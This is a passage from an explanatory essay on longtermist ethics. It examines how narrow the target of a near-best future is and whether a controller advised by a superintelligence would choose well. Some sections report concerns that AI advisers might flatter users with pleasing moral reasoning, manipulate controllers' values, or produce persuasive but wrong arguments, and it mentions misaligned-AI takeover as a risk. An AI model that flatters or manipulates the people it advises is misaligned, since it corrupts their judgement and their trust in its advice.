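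The essay's formal definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in the five-factor model. Only about 0.6% of futures reach half that value.

The number of factors makes a large difference. This table keeps the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future and repeats the calculation.

| Number of factors | Mean value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
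|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

A future can do well on nearly everything and still miss the target. If it scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.3 on the fifth, its average is 0.78, but the product of the scores is only 0.20, below the required 0.24.

The target is narrow almost entirely because the model multiplies its five scores. If it averaged them instead, about 69% of futures would reach half the value of the 99.9th-percentile future. The model assumes that value is a product, so that assumption needs separate support. The case for it is strong for a total utilitarian, because total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by their average length and their average wellbeing per year. The case is weaker for goods such as freedom and diversity, because a world of happy,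 free clones may be missing something important without being nearly worthless.

### Which moral views are demanding

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for a narrow target without the toy model, by sorting moral views according to how value grows with resources. They consider the futures that would be likely if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view "fussy" if very few of those futures, say fewer than 1%, are mostly great by its standard, and "easygoing" if many are.

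A narrow target can be likely to be hit if people aim for it. *Better Futures* (2025), the MacAskill series that the essay belongs to, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but powered flight is common because engineers aim for it.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources put to equally good use produce twice the value. A mostly-great future then requires people to use most of the resources in the affectable universe for almost exactly the right thing. If each parcel of matter contributes to the total value independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources. It might be a planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The best possible future would consist of as many copies of that arrangement as possible.

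This argument works only if the best uses of resources are much better than nearly all the others, so that value per unit of resources has a "fat-tailed" distribution. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are all distributed this way, and the value of experiences may be too. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have done it.

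This is weak evidence about what a future civilisation could create, because it is about how people remember human experiences. But someone who is unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should still expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones, because the possibility of enormous differences dominates the average.

People who dislike the extreme gambles that linear views favour may prefer a bounded view, on which value levels off as good things accumulate. The most natural version caps the value of the universe as a whole. But the universe is much larger than the part astronomers can observe, and it may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the good things added. Similarly, a billionaire gains almost exactly as much from a second extra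 pound as from the first, even though money has diminishing returns. In practice, this view is therefore linear and just as demanding. The argument depends on there being many other beings whose lives matter. If humanity is alone in a finite universe, its own achievements could come close enough to the cap for their added value to level off.

**Views that cap humanity's contribution.** A view can also cap the value of the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If the cap is very high, value is still close to linear over everything humanity could reach. If it is low enough, a single flourishing solar system could achieve most of the value humanity could add, without any need to settle the galaxies.

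This has the awkward consequence that one option can count as better than a second even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. It amounts to caring about humanity's share of the good at the expense of the total.

How demanding such a view is depends on how it combines good things with bad ones. Suppose that one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit, and that one solar system of misery is equally bad. Suppose also that a civilisation settles the solar systems of all 10²² stars in the affectable universe, and that all but one of them are happy.

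If we add up the goods and the bads separately and apply a limit to each, the goods are worth almost 1 and the misery is worth −0.5. A flaw affecting one part in 10²² is then enough to keep the future just short of being mostly great. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, that is like spending four-millionths of a cent on something bad. So on a view of this kind, a mostly great future needs very little space but can contain almost nothing bad, and even less if bad things weigh more than good ones or have no lower limit.

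If we instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, one miserable solar system among 10²² makes no noticeable difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only this kind of view easily satisfied, and only when the limit on humanity's contribution is low.

They think this view has serious problems of its own. It implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by a million galaxies of happiness, is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great. Some versions avoid this by multiplying average wellbeing, which one solar system would barely change, by a measure of population that levels off. But a view of this kind can also favour extinction. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst outweighs a near-certainty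 of the best.

These are good reasons to doubt the easily satisfied view, but the demanding views have consequences that are just as hard to accept. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed paradise. If we count goods and bads separately, a single bad solar system can cancel half the value of a universe of happy ones. The case for the demanding views also depends on how likely each is to be right, not on how many kinds there are. Someone who finds the guaranteed paradise obviously better could reasonably treat that as strong evidence for the easily satisfied view, despite its problems.

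### When the controller is unsure

A controller who doesn't know which view is right has to weigh them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views, one unbounded and two bounded. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the bounded ones. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia would be mostly great.

That average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the assumption because it makes the weight of a moral view depend on astronomy. From around the 1920s, cosmologists realized that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in response, which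 seems absurd.

The choice of method can reverse a decision. Suppose a controller has two options:

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Riskier | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the controller assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every moral view, the safer option is much better, and the riskier one is far worse than extinction. If they adjust the views so that the typical spread of outcomes is equally important on each, the safer option is only slightly better. If they compare the views in pairs, looking for judgements on which each pair agrees, the riskier option is much better. Two controllers with equally good intentions and the same moral uncertainty could therefore make opposite choices about whether to risk everyone's lives.

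### Objections

The toy model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, such as one in which a civilisation spreads suffering across the galaxies. When a reader raised negative futures in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum in April 2026, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused. He said they didn't think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore.

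Including futures with negative value hardly changes how narrow the target is, but it could lower the average a lot. If 3% of futures in the five-factor model had a value of −1, the mean would fall from 0.03 to about zero. A controller would then have much less reason to help civilisation expand before improving its values, because expansion multiplies harm as well as good.

The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population ethics too. In the extreme case, where all five scores are always equal, the share of futures that are mostly great rises from 1.5% to about 13%, and the mean rises from 0.03 to 0.17, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged. If the factors are correlated, improving the way a society makes decisions may do more good than getting any one question right.

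The researcher Carl Shulman made a related criticism in a comment on the essay. He argued that if value is so fragile, people who fix one problem will still get many others wrong, and the future will still be an extreme failure. He thinks there is more to gain in worlds where wealth, bargaining and better reasoning lead people to get most things right, as long as a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship doesn't stop them.

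How much this matters depends on the number of factors. Guaranteeing a perfect score on one factor always doubles the mean. With five factors, the mean rises from 1/32 to 1/16, which is a real gain, but with a hundred factors it remains almost exactly zero.

Some people reject this standard and hold what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", the view that a future is mostly great if people have plenty and can live as they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that abundance and freedom don't settle the hard questions, such as whether digital minds should be free too. This is a fair reply to liberals who haven't decided which beings count morally.

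This reply is weaker against person-affecting views, whose holders don't regard an empty galaxy as a loss. It shows that their paradise might contain an injustice, but gives them no reason to think the paradise is too small. Many such views also can't compare futures containing different people, so they fail the completeness axiom, and the survey of demanding views leaves them out. The survey's conclusion covers only moral views that fit the scale, and people with other views can reasonably say that it doesn't apply to them. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book on the long-term future, Plant disputes that premises such as "future people count" are as simple as MacAskill suggests.

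Calling a future a failure when everybody in it is happy can also seem perverse. Moorhouse partly agrees, writing in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that there may be a "missing mood" in how the essay measures value. A low value means only that something much better was possible. A future worth 0.00001 could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history so far, though the number makes it sound barren.

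Whether the shortfall counts as a catastrophe depends partly on the definition. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post about whether reducing existential risk should come first, argued that most lock-ins that steer the world away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. For a controller, the label matters less than whether they could do better without putting the wonderful future at risk.

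### Survival multiplied by flourishing

If most futures fall far short of the best, we may gain more by improving them than by making sure people survive to see them. MacAskill argues this using the two-part model from the previous section, in which the expected value of the future is Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. He thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, and that the expected value of the future if we survive is less than 10% of the value of the best future.

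If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk to survival this century, including takeover by a misaligned AI, would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Increasing Flourishing to 12.5%, a modest improvement in the futures where people survive, would also raise it to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

Solving either problem completely would make the difference even larger. Guaranteeing survival adds 0.02, while guaranteeing the best feasible future after survival adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the estimates:

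| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing, as a multiple of the gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The second row shows why the argument about demanding views matters. Someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.8, and expects something like it after survival, has no reason here to put flourishing first. The five-factor model supports a much lower estimate. Its mean of 0.031 is about 5% of the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, though this doesn't account for anyone's efforts to do better.

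A supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell gives a further reason to favour flourishing, which is that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also have the least valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Overall, Flourishing averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. But anyone who learns that they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that the world is badly run, so the future they have saved is worth on average only 1.9% of the best, about a fifth of the overall average.

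The numbers are made up, and the correlation could be in the opposite direction. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than people now expect, an AI takeover might be more likely, but a future without one could also have more value.

None of these calculations show how to raise Flourishing. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and he says it is why he isn't confident that work on flourishing should take priority over work on survival. He and Trammell guess that flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger in scale than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying those guesses together would make work on flourishing at least ten times as valuable as work on survival. They claim only that it is at least "in the same ballpark", so they evidently don't take the guesses literally.

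There are several reasons to expect slow progress. A single government or charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rights for digital minds and rules for settling space would require laws, and often international agreements. People alive today might also oppose such laws, because they would bear the burdens while others received most of the benefits. And the work might come too late, since the field of AI safety took many years to build and superintelligence could arrive before a new field matured.

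MacAskill and Trammell reply that AI safety once looked hopeless too, with almost nowhere to work or donate, until research and new organisations made it possible to help. That is encouraging, but a field can grow much faster than it solves its central problem. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a different reason for hope. If values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, people may be able to influence whether that happens and what gets locked in.

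Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* said that even people who aim for the island will probably miss it, and suggested the more modest goal of improving the ship so that society reliably moves towards better waters. In practice the two approaches may overlap, because MacAskill doesn't want anyone to commit to a particular vision of the best future now, and his proposals include better ways of making large decisions. They lead to different decisions when a controller must choose between a dependable improvement and a small chance of something vastly better.

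An alignment researcher who commented on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that any of these questions needed answers yet. The researcher argued that if developers solve alignment and basically well-intentioned people end up in control, they can take their time working out the answers with a superintelligence's help. The reply included a concession that tractability was still unclear. If the commenter is right, the most useful way to promote flourishing is to influence who ends up in control, though this helps only if well-intentioned people with excellent advice would find the right answers and act on them.

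## Whether a well-advised controller would choose well

A superintelligence that can design medicines and spacecraft can presumably also help its controller work out what a good future would be. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how much that help would achieve. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, have a good chance of bringing about a mostly-great future.

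### The case for trusting the controller

A dictator who controls an aligned superintelligence and has no rivals left to fear may believe many false things, but the AI can correct them. That alone could settle many moral disputes, because people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about facts. For example, two people who want the same things for the dying may disagree about euthanasia because they expect legalising it to have different consequences. The AI could also point out contradictions in the dictator's views that the dictator would then recognise as mistakes.

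The questions that remain may be hard only because human brains are bad at philosophy. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. A superintelligence could do much better. It could run billions of simulations of the dictator thinking for millions of years, from different starting points, and explain what the simulated dictators concluded. The dictator would already have everything a person could ordinarily want, so they would give up almost nothing by using the rest of the universe for whatever is best.

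Ordinary experience somewhat supports this argument. When people think hard about a moral question, they often reach a view they would have accepted earlier if they had heard the reasons. Anyone choosing a ruler for the universe might sensibly care less about the candidates' current opinions than about how hard they would try to find out what was right.

For the argument to work, the controller has to form true beliefs about what makes a future good, come to want that future, and bring it about. All three together can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each step has a 60% chance given the ones before it (a made-up figure), the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

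Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly discuss a broader possibility, WAM-convergence (for "widespread, accurate, and motivational"), in which most people with power would arrive at the right moral view and want to act on it. A dictator wouldn't need the convergence to be widespread, but nobody else could make up for the dictator's mistakes.

### Wanting the good, whatever it turns out to be

People can want to do good in two ways, and superintelligent advice affects them very differently. *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the distinction with a man called Bob who asks to speak to the manager. If he asks because the manager is his friend, he would lose interest if he heard that someone else had the job. Philosophers say that he wants to see the manager *de re*, roughly "of the thing itself". If Bob has a complaint, he wants to see whoever the manager is, and may try to find out who that is.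 In that case, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*, "of what is said".

Suppose a controller wants to fill the galaxy with forests because she believes forests are the best thing possible, and the AI then convinces her that something else would be better. If she still wants forests, she wanted the good only de re, and the AI's advice will just help her grow them. If she changes her plan, she wanted the good at least partly de dicto, and only in this case can she use the AI to find out that her goals are wrong.

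Many philosophers regard de dicto motivation, the desire to do what is best whatever that turns out to be, as a kind of fetish. Bernard Williams made the classic complaint with the example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Williams said that the man has had one thought too many if he needs to work out that morality permits him to save her. This is a good point about marriages, but if near-best futures are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, a controller who never asks what is best would reach one only by coincidence.

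### What agreement and progress so far can tell us

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is shallow, so it may not show that humans already share the same basic values and need only a little help to see it. In their view, people agree on these goods because they are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement could end once people can design new kinds of minds. They think the same of the present agreement between rival theories of wellbeing.

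Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a controller with no rivals.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. If two people's views started at the same point and wandered at random across a plane, the expected distance between them would grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart on average. This model assumes that nothing draws their views together, though. If some moral arguments are better than others, and people can recognise them, more reflection could bring people closer to agreement.

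The history of moral progress is weaker evidence of such a pull than it looks. Over a few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and accepted democracy and women's rights. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialise, people move from traditional towards secular values, and then put more weight on self-expression. We judge these changes by the values they gave us, so they would seem to lead in the right direction anyway. To illustrate this, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's story of friends standing along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of reflected light pointing straight at them.

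The trend might also depend on conditions that superintelligence would end. If liberal values spread because liberal societies had stronger economies, that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. The trend may not be worldwide, either. A study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't vetted, found that views in Western countries and the rest of the world have diverged over the last 40 years on matters such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality.

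Even if the progress is real, the way it happened may not work for the problems that remain. Enslaved people, workers and women campaigned for themselves, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't, and neither can people who never come into existence. Engineers could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. Somebody has to work out what is right in these cases without hearing from the victims, and a superintelligent adviser would be most valuable here if its moral reasoning were good.

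### Whether an AI would be a good moral adviser

An AI can be superhuman at physics but mediocre at ethics. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said he saw no strong reason an AI couldn't reason morally as people do. But skills are much easier to train when training can draw on many uncontroversial right answers, and people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. He thought it reasonable to worry that AIs would learn something that resembles good moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

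A controller may find it hard to notice when a superintelligence gives bad moral advice. A badly designed bridge eventually falls down, but a flattering account of what justice requires could satisfy a controller forever. A system could have this weakness and still count as superintelligent if the definition requires it to excel at almost every kind of thinking rather than all of them.

Good reasoning also needs starting points, and human intuitions may be poor ones. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires addressing the possibility that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that discredits them. For example, evolution would have favoured people who cared more about their relatives than about strangers, whether or not relatives matter more. An AI that extrapolates carefully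 from such intuitions could preserve any distortion in them. If it discards every intuition with an evolutionary history, it may have little left to reason from.

### The dilemma

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) recasts the two positions as the ends of a spectrum of what would happen if people had to restate their values in terms of a new and better picture of the world. At the antirealist end, people with very similar values would end up far apart, while at the realist end, even people with very different values would end up close together, perhaps because they had been responding to different aspects of the same thing. Readers who find the metaphysics obscure can treat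 the dilemma as a question about which of these would happen.

**If realism is true**, there is a truth for people who reason well to agree on, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely than under antirealism. But that truth doesn't depend on what people want, so it could be far from anything they want and might strike most of them as weird or even alien.

Whether a controller would follow good moral advice depends partly on how moral belief works. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, a controller who suspects that the moral truth would motivate them to act against their own interests may prefer not to hear it, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, so a controller could accept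 the truth and do nothing about it, like someone who agrees they should give more to charity but doesn't.

This side of the dilemma shows how a controller could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. A moral truth could be surprising and still appeal to people once they understood it. It is also hard for people to avoid learning something when they have no idea what it is.

For the case where antirealism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes, or on the attitudes an idealised version of that person would have. On this view, what is good is much closer to what people want, but different people's idealised selves no longer have any reason to agree.

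Even two classical utilitarians might not agree closely enough. They would need the same account of what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had. Derek Parfit observed that satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If the best experiences are far better than nearly all others, each utilitarian could think the other's ideal universe wastes most of its potential value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences for such close agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

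One reply is that minds of all kinds could agree to create the experiences that are most attractive to those who have them and prevent the most repellent ones. But people often value experiences they find unattractive, such as those that take them out of their comfort zone. Some commenters on the essay replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a person at the end of a long process of reflection would be extraordinarily different from the one who started it. They liken the commenters' hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

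If subjectivism is true, what is good for a person to promote depends on that person's idealised attitudes. A dictator who reflects well and acts on the result has then chosen well by their own standard, but may have wasted the universe by everyone else's. So a subjectivist who trusts a well-advised dictator has to believe that the dictator's reflection would lead to attitudes close to the subjectivist's own, and subjectivism gives little reason to expect that.

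Both sides of the dilemma assume that the target is narrow. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse described someone who would be satisfied if their own neighbourhood were as they want it and the rest of the universe contained nothing morally repugnant. Such a person can be optimistic without expecting anyone else's views to converge with theirs. Moorhouse thinks views like this are less tenable than they look but "not totally doomed".

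### Which idealised self should the controller obey?

A controller might try to avoid all this by telling the AI to do whatever the controller would want if they knew everything and thought about it for long enough. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that there may be no definite answer to what someone would want under those conditions. He had been inclined to think that you should value what an idealised version of you would value.

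His main illustration is an imaginary version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" shows him a perfect world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something that no human concept covers. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He tells the ordinary Joe that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. The question is whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious that a human can't, or has simply become an alien.

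The same problem comes up on a human scale. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. If "full information" includes reading the novel, the altruist's idealised self is an egoist. The altruist might call this change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it an insight afterwards.

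If there were an independent moral truth, the better procedure would be the one more likely to find it. A subjectivist can't say that, because the procedure is supposed to settle what is valuable in the first place. Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose one:

- **Find a procedure that is best for everyone.** Full information is the natural candidate, but it may matter in what order someone learns things, and knowing every fact doesn't tell them how to resolve a conflict between two things they care about.
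- **Use the procedure the person now prefers.** People are often torn about how to reflect, and they can be wrong about it. Some would choose a method that fixed their present beliefs before they had learned much.
- **Use the procedure their idealised self would prefer.** This is circular. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

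Some of the uncertainty may be harmless. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so idealised selves can agree on what to rule out even when they disagree about what is best. That agreement could be enough to keep a controller from committing an atrocity, but it helps much less in finding a near-best future, where small differences could matter enormously.

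Carlsmith concludes that people have to treat their possible selves as advisers and do some of the choosing themselves. So a controller who thinks they have delegated the whole decision has still made an important part of it by choosing a method of reflection, perhaps without noticing.

### Human safety problems

Even advice given in good faith could damage the values it is supposed to serve. In posts from December 2018, listed on the forum LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that humans probably have the same kinds of safety problems as AI systems.

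Machine learning systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training. Small changes to an input can also make them go badly wrong, as when a program labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda a gibbon. Such inputs are called "adversarial examples". Evolution and upbringing prepared human values for a narrow range of situations. Wei Dai suspects that outside this range people's judgements could be close to random, and that an AI could push people out of it without meaning any harm. It might give them power faster than they could develop morally, or invent entertainments they couldn't resist. An AI that sincerely searched for whatever its controller would like most might, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples. It could also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

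Other people's AIs might deliberately manipulate the controller's values, and Wei Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage. An AI trained to manipulate someone can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has adopted the intended values. A defending AI has the harder job of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. The controller could block all outside messages, but that would also block people who might correct their mistakes. This would be a large loss for someone who is morally uncertain but a small one for a fanatic who believes they have nothing left to learn.

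One commenter replied that people can reason explicitly, so they can often tell when a situation is unfamiliar and their quick judgements aren't reliable. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but thought these checks would fail under pressure from a much more capable persuader. In his view, cults and Nazism show that human persuaders can already sometimes overcome both.

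Another commenter thought reflection was the dangerous part, because if a grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, the gut feeling against killing is what saves them. Wei Dai answered with a case where gut feelings give little guidance. A player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if nobody plans to restart it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in another copy. Always leaving the game running could also be wrong, because across a civilisation it could waste resources that might have supported much better lives.

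They may both be right. A controller would need strong intuitions to resist a monstrous theory, and a theory for cases where intuitions give no clear answer, but would have no obvious rule for telling which situation they are in. All of this rests on an analogy with machines, which doesn't show how often people's values would fail. Wei Dai has said he would welcome research into how serious the problem is.

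### Whether the controller would listen

Even if the AI's moral reasoning is excellent and its controller's values are intact, the controller still has to want the advice. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it but seldom whether it is wrong. A controller could similarly tell a superintelligence to reflect on ethics at length but never to question the controller's religion or the importance of the controller's nation.

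Most people would probably overrule their wiser selves at least sometimes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you couldn't justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, but you would probably still buy the present.

Explaining the reasons may not help much either. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of study might not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill invite readers to imagine explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A superintelligence would explain things better, but that wouldn't improve the controller's ability to understand them. The controller could accept the conclusion on trust, or let the AI enhance their mind until they understood it. Accepting it on trust requires a strong prior wish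 to defer, and enhancement again raises Carlsmith's question of whether the enhanced person's values are still the controller's own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on the good de dicto as senseless, assume that it wouldn't change their minds, or find their idealised self repellent. This is a guess about other people's psychology, but it is plausible because few people today act as though they were profoundly ignorant about morality and keen to learn.

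One commenter was more hopeful, telling Stein-Perlman that the faction wanting to make the most of the universe might grow. The commenter argued that as people and institutions became richer, they would learn how much more value was possible than they had imagined, and that an aligned AI would help them achieve it. The commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson's speculation that a central government might try to ban interstellar colonies because it couldn't control them, but doubted that the desire for control would suppress the urge to explore.

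Stein-Perlman expected the public debate, at least in the United States, to be poor and to focus on privacy and the future of work. When people did think about space, they would picture humans flying around in spaceships and argue about what those humans should do, without asking whether such decisions should be based on present human judgement at all. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the commenter seemed to assume an AI would serve everybody's preferences, when an aligned AI would more likely do what its controller said.

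Neither had data about what people would do with such power. The commenter's mechanism is reasonable, since someone who has never considered the distant galaxies might become interested when an AI described what could happen there. But a controller who is interested in expansion may not be interested in what is best, and could settle 20 billion galaxies and fill them with monuments.

### Would abundance make controllers generous?

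A controller might also do good because they run out of things to buy for themselves. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, but a thousand vaccinations may do roughly a thousand times as much good as one. We should therefore expect people to put more of each extra pound towards altruistic purposes as they get richer, even if they care about these only a little.

*Convergence and Compromise* expresses this with the formula

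U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where U is how satisfied the person is, x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on others. The function f levels off as x grows, while the benefit from y keeps rising at the same rate. Suppose f(x) is 10 times the natural logarithm of x, with money in millions of dollars. An extra million spent on themselves then adds about 10/x, which falls to 1, the value of an extra million spent on others, when x is 10. The person keeps the first $10 million and gives away everything above it. Someone with $5 million gives nothing, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with $10 billion gives 99.9%. A controller of galaxies would give practically everything.

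Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this. If people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of them will probably go towards the desires that take the most resources to satisfy. But those desires may be selfish. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. They might want to collect galaxies, or to have a bigger galactic art installation than their rival's. That last desire can never be satisfied, because the rival keeps building too. An unselfish desire can also be misguided, such as a wish to spread a false religion to every star.

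Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how much today's billionaires give away. Billionaires have about $16 trillion between them. At a real return of 5% a year, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that. This "weakly suggests", they write, that even vastly greater wealth wouldn't much increase the share that people spend on altruism.

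This is very weak evidence, partly because the figure for billionaires' giving is a rough inference rather than a count of what they gave. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If they also did a quarter of the giving, they gave a little under $50 billion.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that philanthropy is perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires *spend*. If billionaires give $50 billion, that means they spend between $50 billion and $200 billion on themselves, and at least $550 billion of the $800 billion is neither given nor consumed. These figures fit the idea that billionaires have run out of selfish uses for their money, but they don't show that the rest goes to good causes. Some of it may go to charity later, and some may stay invested because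 its owners enjoy running companies or having influence. A controller might likewise keep galaxies without doing much with them.

Billionaires are also an odd sample to generalise from, since people who care little about money seldom accumulate that much of it. Controllers wouldn't be a typical sample either. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* takes into account that a person who seizes power isn't a typical person. And no billionaire has had a superintelligent adviser or been so rich that giving away 99.9% would make no difference to their life.

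### Could the controller succeed without aiming at the good?

A controller who pursued their own good, and let everyone else pursue theirs, might end up near the best future without aiming for it. Similarly, very few people in history tried to make the whole world rich, but trade between people trying to enrich themselves made it far richer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one set of assumptions under which self-interest could lead to a good future. Suppose that only wellbeing matters, and that people directly notice the goodness of their experiences, as they notice pain. People seeking pleasure for themselves would then gradually discover the best experiences and fill the world with them. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds quite unlike ours. We couldn't find out what those experiences are like while remaining as we are, just as a bat can't find out what it is like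 to be human while remaining a bat. And people pursuing their own interests would have no reason to create other beings who could have those experiences.

Some good things, such as knowledge, are useful for almost any plan, but that is also not enough to ensure that a controller would choose well. A controller who values knowledge, beauty or other people's happiness only as a means will stop producing it once it has served its purpose. Similarly, someone who reads to be well informed will own some books, but far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

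### From intention to result

The last step looks easiest for a dictator, since nobody can veto the plan. With many powerful actors, competition could lead to a future that none of them chose, even if they all shared the same moral view. False beliefs about ordinary facts are a danger in either case. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention ideas so contagious that considering them is almost enough to make someone adopt them, and that then discourage people from changing their minds again. An earlier decision might also have put the best futures out of reach before the controller understood what they were.

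Overall, they think widespread convergence on the right values is unlikely, and that deals between groups with different values offer more hope. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after coming across some of the arguments for optimism, then lowered it to 5–10% after analysing them further.

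### Acting under uncertainty about convergence

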